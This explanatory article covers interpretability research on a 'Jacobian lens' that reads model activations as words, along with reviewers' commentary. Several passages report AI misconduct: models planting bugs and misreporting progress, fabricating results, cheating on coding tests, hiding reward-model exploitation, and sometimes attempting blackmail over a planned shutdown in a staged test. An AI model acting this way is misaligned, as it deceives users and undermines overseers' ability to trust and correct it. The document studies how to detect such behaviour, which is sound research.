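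Gurnee and colleagues wanted names that nobody had to make up, so they took them from the model's own vocabulary. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction for each token in three steps:

1. For one layer, calculate how a tiny change in the activation at one point in a text would change the final layer, at that point and at every later one.
2. Average these effects over many positions and 1,000 prompts. The result is a table of numbers, J, for that layer.
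3. Combine J with W, the table that the model uses to turn its final layer into a score for each token.

The scores for a new activation h are roughly W × J × h. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say at some point. Averaging matters because a direction could lead to a word in one context for reasons specific to that context.

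The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When it completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in the readout of the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then replaced the "spider" part of the activation with the same amount of "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, a swap produced the answer that fit the new word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

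The researchers also swapped the answers directly, to check whether the "spider" direction simply contains some "8". Swaps of the unspoken step took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth, so the model seems to use "spider" before it has worked out "8".

They also tested whether these directions influence what the model reports more than others that carry the same concept. They split each concept's direction, obtained from the "Tell me about" prompts, into a part made of a few lens directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation, but swapping it for another concept's put that concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

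This is good evidence that the readouts are more than associations. But a word's influence depends on the task, as an experiment with eight passages shows. Each passage was in a language that the text never named, such as Spanish. The model had to perform one of four tasks with the passage, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for another language, such as French.

| Task | Was "Spanish" in the readout? | Effect of swapping it for "French" |
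|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Yes | The model answered "French" |
| Name a famous author in that language | Yes | García Márquez became Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Yes | None: it continued in Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway through | Yes | None: it still noticed the change |

The word appeared about equally often in all four tasks, so someone who saw only the readout could not have told when the model was relying on the word. The model must have had some other record of the language to keep writing Spanish.

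The readout for the length of a line of text changed with the task. When the model only had to break lines at the right width, number words were almost entirely absent. When it had to say how long a line was, they appeared, and replacing the forties with the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. A word's absence from the readout therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the information.

A single swap can also change the answers to several questions. After the researchers exchanged "France" for "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent in reply to three different questions. This pattern is closer to what people mean by believing something than any single answer is, because a belief normally affects many judgments. But only 76 of 192 swaps across countries, months, animals and numbers succeeded, rising to 101 at double strength. Swaps between numbers succeeded least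 often, perhaps because the model stores numbers in directions that don't match any one token.

Anthropic published invited reviews of the paper as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One reviewer, Neel Nanda, leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the insides of language models. He was persuaded that models keep intermediate steps in a kind of working memory and that the lens gives approximate access to it. He and two junior researchers repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model from another developer. They reproduced the results on multilingual prompts and found a weak effect on what the model reported. Their experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, which Nanda thinks could be because they made errors or because Qwen is less capable. In the two-step factual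 questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the unspoken step, so those results don't show that Qwen used the step.

### "Fake" in four settings

Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens on conversations in which a model might be hiding something. Some came from tests that Anthropic ran before releasing Opus 4.6. Anthropic had discussed another in the system card for Opus 4.5, the report it published with that model. The word "fake" appeared repeatedly, and the researchers interpreted it differently each time.

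| What the model was doing | Words in the readout | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 was reading emails in a staged scenario | fake, fictional | It recognized that the scenario was artificial |
| Opus 4.5 was reading fabricated search results | fake, injection, fraud, poison | It recognized an attempt to manipulate it |
| Opus 4.6 had failed to find a bug and was about to plant one | panic, fake | It intended to deceive |
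| A model trained to cheat was starting an ordinary coding task | fake, secretly, trick | It had a deceptive disposition |

Each interpretation is plausible, but none comes from the word "fake" alone. In the first two cases someone else has made something up, and in the third the model is about to. The researchers could tell the cases apart because they had the transcripts and, in the staged cases, knew how the situation was set up.

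The search results contained a claim that Anthropic had closed its team for studying the insides of models. Opus 4.5 didn't mention the results in its reply and instead reported invented progress in the field. "Injection" and "poison" fit the view that the model had spotted a trick, since a prompt injection is text planted to manipulate a model. But the model was also about to make something up, and "fake" by itself would fit that too.

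In another test, Opus 4.6 replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value and didn't tell the user. The word "hiding" appeared in the readout before the tool had returned anything. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word to the model's instructions, which described tool calls as private. Someone who took it as a sign of intent would have concluded that the model was planning to conceal an error it had not yet seen.

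The researchers acknowledge that the lens lists words without the relations between them, which explains much of this ambiguity. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" can appear together without any sign of how the model connects them, and "fake", "report" and "user" would not show who is faking what. Many concepts also need more than one token, and some readouts make no sense to anyone.

Mentioning a concept can be enough to put it in the readout. In another experiment, the model was told to think about a concept, or to ignore it, while copying out an unrelated sentence. The concept appeared less often when the model was told to ignore it than when it was told to think about it, but more often than when it was given no instruction. Just mentioning the concept could have almost as much effect as asking the model to focus on it. A conversation about fraud is therefore likely to produce fraud-related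 words whatever the model intends.

The last row of the table comes from a model whose developers first trained it on documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests. They then trained it on real coding tasks, where it learned to cheat, and finally gave it safety training, which only partly worked. Gurnee and colleagues counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" at the start of its replies to 40 coding prompts. A comparison model without any of this training produced almost none of these words.

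The words were already common when the model had trained only on the documents and had not yet practised cheating, which suggests that some of the signal reflects what the model had read about. But their count rose after the model learned to cheat and fell after safety training, as one would expect if the signal also followed its behaviour. The same words appeared when a user asked for ordinary code to check credit card numbers, where there was no test to cheat on. They are therefore better evidence of how the model was trained than of whether a particular reply is deceptive.

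A second model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the systems that scored its replies during training, and to hide this from users. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its readouts even when someone asked it to multiply 17 by 23, but never in a comparison model's readouts. Nanda was very impressed by this result because other researchers had needed a lot of work to find the hidden objective. He was less impressed by the result for the model that cheated, because he suspects such a broad change is easy to detect. He also warns that this kind of special training can leave a model constantly representing the subject it was trained on, so the results may not carry over to ordinary models.

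Nanda expects the lens to produce many false positives, either from errors in the method or from people misreading it. He thinks it is clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses about a model's behaviour but less useful for confirming them, and he would like to see data on its error rates. The calculation for the invented feature used assumed values for these rates.

Nanda's own team's work with Qwen illustrates the difficulty. When the model read puns, crossword clues and lines of poetry, the team noticed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" in the readout. Pushing the activations away from these tokens made the model less likely to recognize a pun or continue a rhyme. However, the tokens also appeared on gibberish, and removing them instead of pushing against them had little effect. The results therefore don't establish that the model was trying to work out what kind of text it was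 reading. Nanda says the tokens may only indicate confusion, and that this kind of steering may simply disrupt the model.

### Knowing that it is a test

The staged emails in the table come from a well-known test in which the model works as an assistant with access to a company's email. The emails show that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. As Sonnet 4.5 read about the affair, "leverage" and part of the word "blackmail" appeared in the readout. "Threat" and "survival" followed when it read about the shutdown.

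Although these words look alarming, the unaltered model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs across six versions of the scenario. The words were poor evidence of what the model would do. They may show that it had considered blackmail, or only that it had recognized what kind of story this was.

Gurnee and colleagues then asked whether the model's good behaviour came from awareness that the situation was a test. They chose words and fragments from the readouts for these prompts, such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", and removed the corresponding directions from the model's activations. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%), up from none. In most of the other runs it still refused on ethical grounds. The researchers conclude that awareness of the test was one cause of the good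 behaviour, but not the only one.

Nanda considers this result confounded. Removing the direction for a word makes the model less likely to say the word, and in this test the model reasons in writing before it acts. If it can't easily write "this is a test", the rest of its reasoning will change, and its decision may change too. He suspects that banning the words from its output would also have greatly reduced how often it mentioned being tested. He still expects a real effect in the same direction, because the unaltered model never attempted blackmail, even in runs where it did not mention a test.

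Comparing the effect of removing the directions from the model's hidden activity with the effect of banning the words from its output would help. If both led to the same amount of blackmail, the experiment would show that what the model writes affects what it does, which few people doubt. If banning the words led to less, the hidden activity would have an effect of its own.

An experiment on honesty has a better control. The researchers took thousands of unfinished tasks, added a question that asked Haiku 4.5 to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on the reflections. They then tested it, without asking it to reflect, on 27 cases in which an agent had planted a bug and had to report on its progress. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 before training to 0.07 after. After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" were also more common in the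 readout before the model wrote anything.

Removing the directions for 176 such words raised the trained model's score to 0.22. The same removal left the original model at 0.25, so it did not make models dishonest in general. On a second test, of 100 role-plays containing a hidden instruction to deceive, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing 63 directions raised it to 0.23 but also raised the original model's score to 0.48, so the effect was less specific to the trained model.

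These results are good evidence that the directions helped produce the honest reports. Calling the directions "honesty" is reasonable if the name refers to that role. We can't tell from the scores whether the model cares about honesty, because they would be the same either way.

### Emotions and whose they are

The same difficulty arises with emotions. Gurnee and colleagues describe a study by Sofroniew and colleagues, who found that a model uses the same internal directions for an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a character in a story or the assistant. If a "fear" direction is active, someone in the conversation is probably afraid, or the text suggests that someone is. But it would be just as active for a frightened user as for a frightened assistant, so its activity barely helps to tell which of the two is afraid (the Bayes factor is close to 1).

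Comparing a base model, trained only to predict text, with the version trained further as an assistant can narrow this down. Gurnee and colleagues gave both versions a message from someone who had taken Tylenol and was no longer in pain. When the dose was a dangerous 8,000 mg, the assistant version's readout included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" while the model was still processing the message. When the dose was a normal 1,000 mg, the readout included "safe" and "safely". The base model's readout included words such as "pain" and "feels" at either dose.

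The user had expressed no alarm, so the warning words most likely reflect the assistant's own assessment. This inference is harder to make for nine messages in which users mentioned a death. The researchers looked for "sorry", "loss", "grief" and "sympathy", which also appeared earlier in the assistant version than in the base model. "Sorry" sounds like part of a reply the assistant is preparing, but "grief" could equally well describe the user.

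In one test, the model had to copy a sentence without thinking about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The assistant version copied the sentence perfectly, but its readout included "bridge" and "damn". Across 40 concepts, "damn" appeared in 82% of the assistant version's trials and words beginning with "fail" in 93%, compared with 30% and 17% for the base model. Neither kind of word appeared when the model was told to think about the concept.

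The words could express annoyance at having failed, or they could be a response to the instruction itself. Gurnee and colleagues offer an interpretation similar to the first, that the words may be a trace of the model monitoring its own thinking, but they call it speculative. The second is possible because people who are told not to think of something usually fail, and the model was trained on a great deal of human writing. The best test would compare trials in which the model failed with trials in which it succeeded, but the forbidden concept appeared in nearly every trial, so there were hardly any successes to compare.

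Even a correct reading of this kind would not show that the model felt anything. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, make this point in their part of the commentary. A person can think that something is bad without feeling bad, and the lens finds only states that correspond to words.

Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences. They compare their results with global workspace theory, which holds that people are conscious of information when many parts of the brain can use it at once, for speech, reasoning and planning. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, see close parallels but advise caution, partly because a model has no body and no lasting memory of events.

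Butlin and his co-authors have a more basic worry about using the theory this way. Scientists developed it by comparing conscious and unconscious states in people. That comparison can't show whether consciousness depends on something those states share, such as living cells or a body to look after. Wide availability may therefore be a good sign of consciousness in a human brain but a poor one in a system that lacks those shared conditions. They think the findings should modestly raise the probability that language models are conscious, and that it is sensible to remain highly uncertain.
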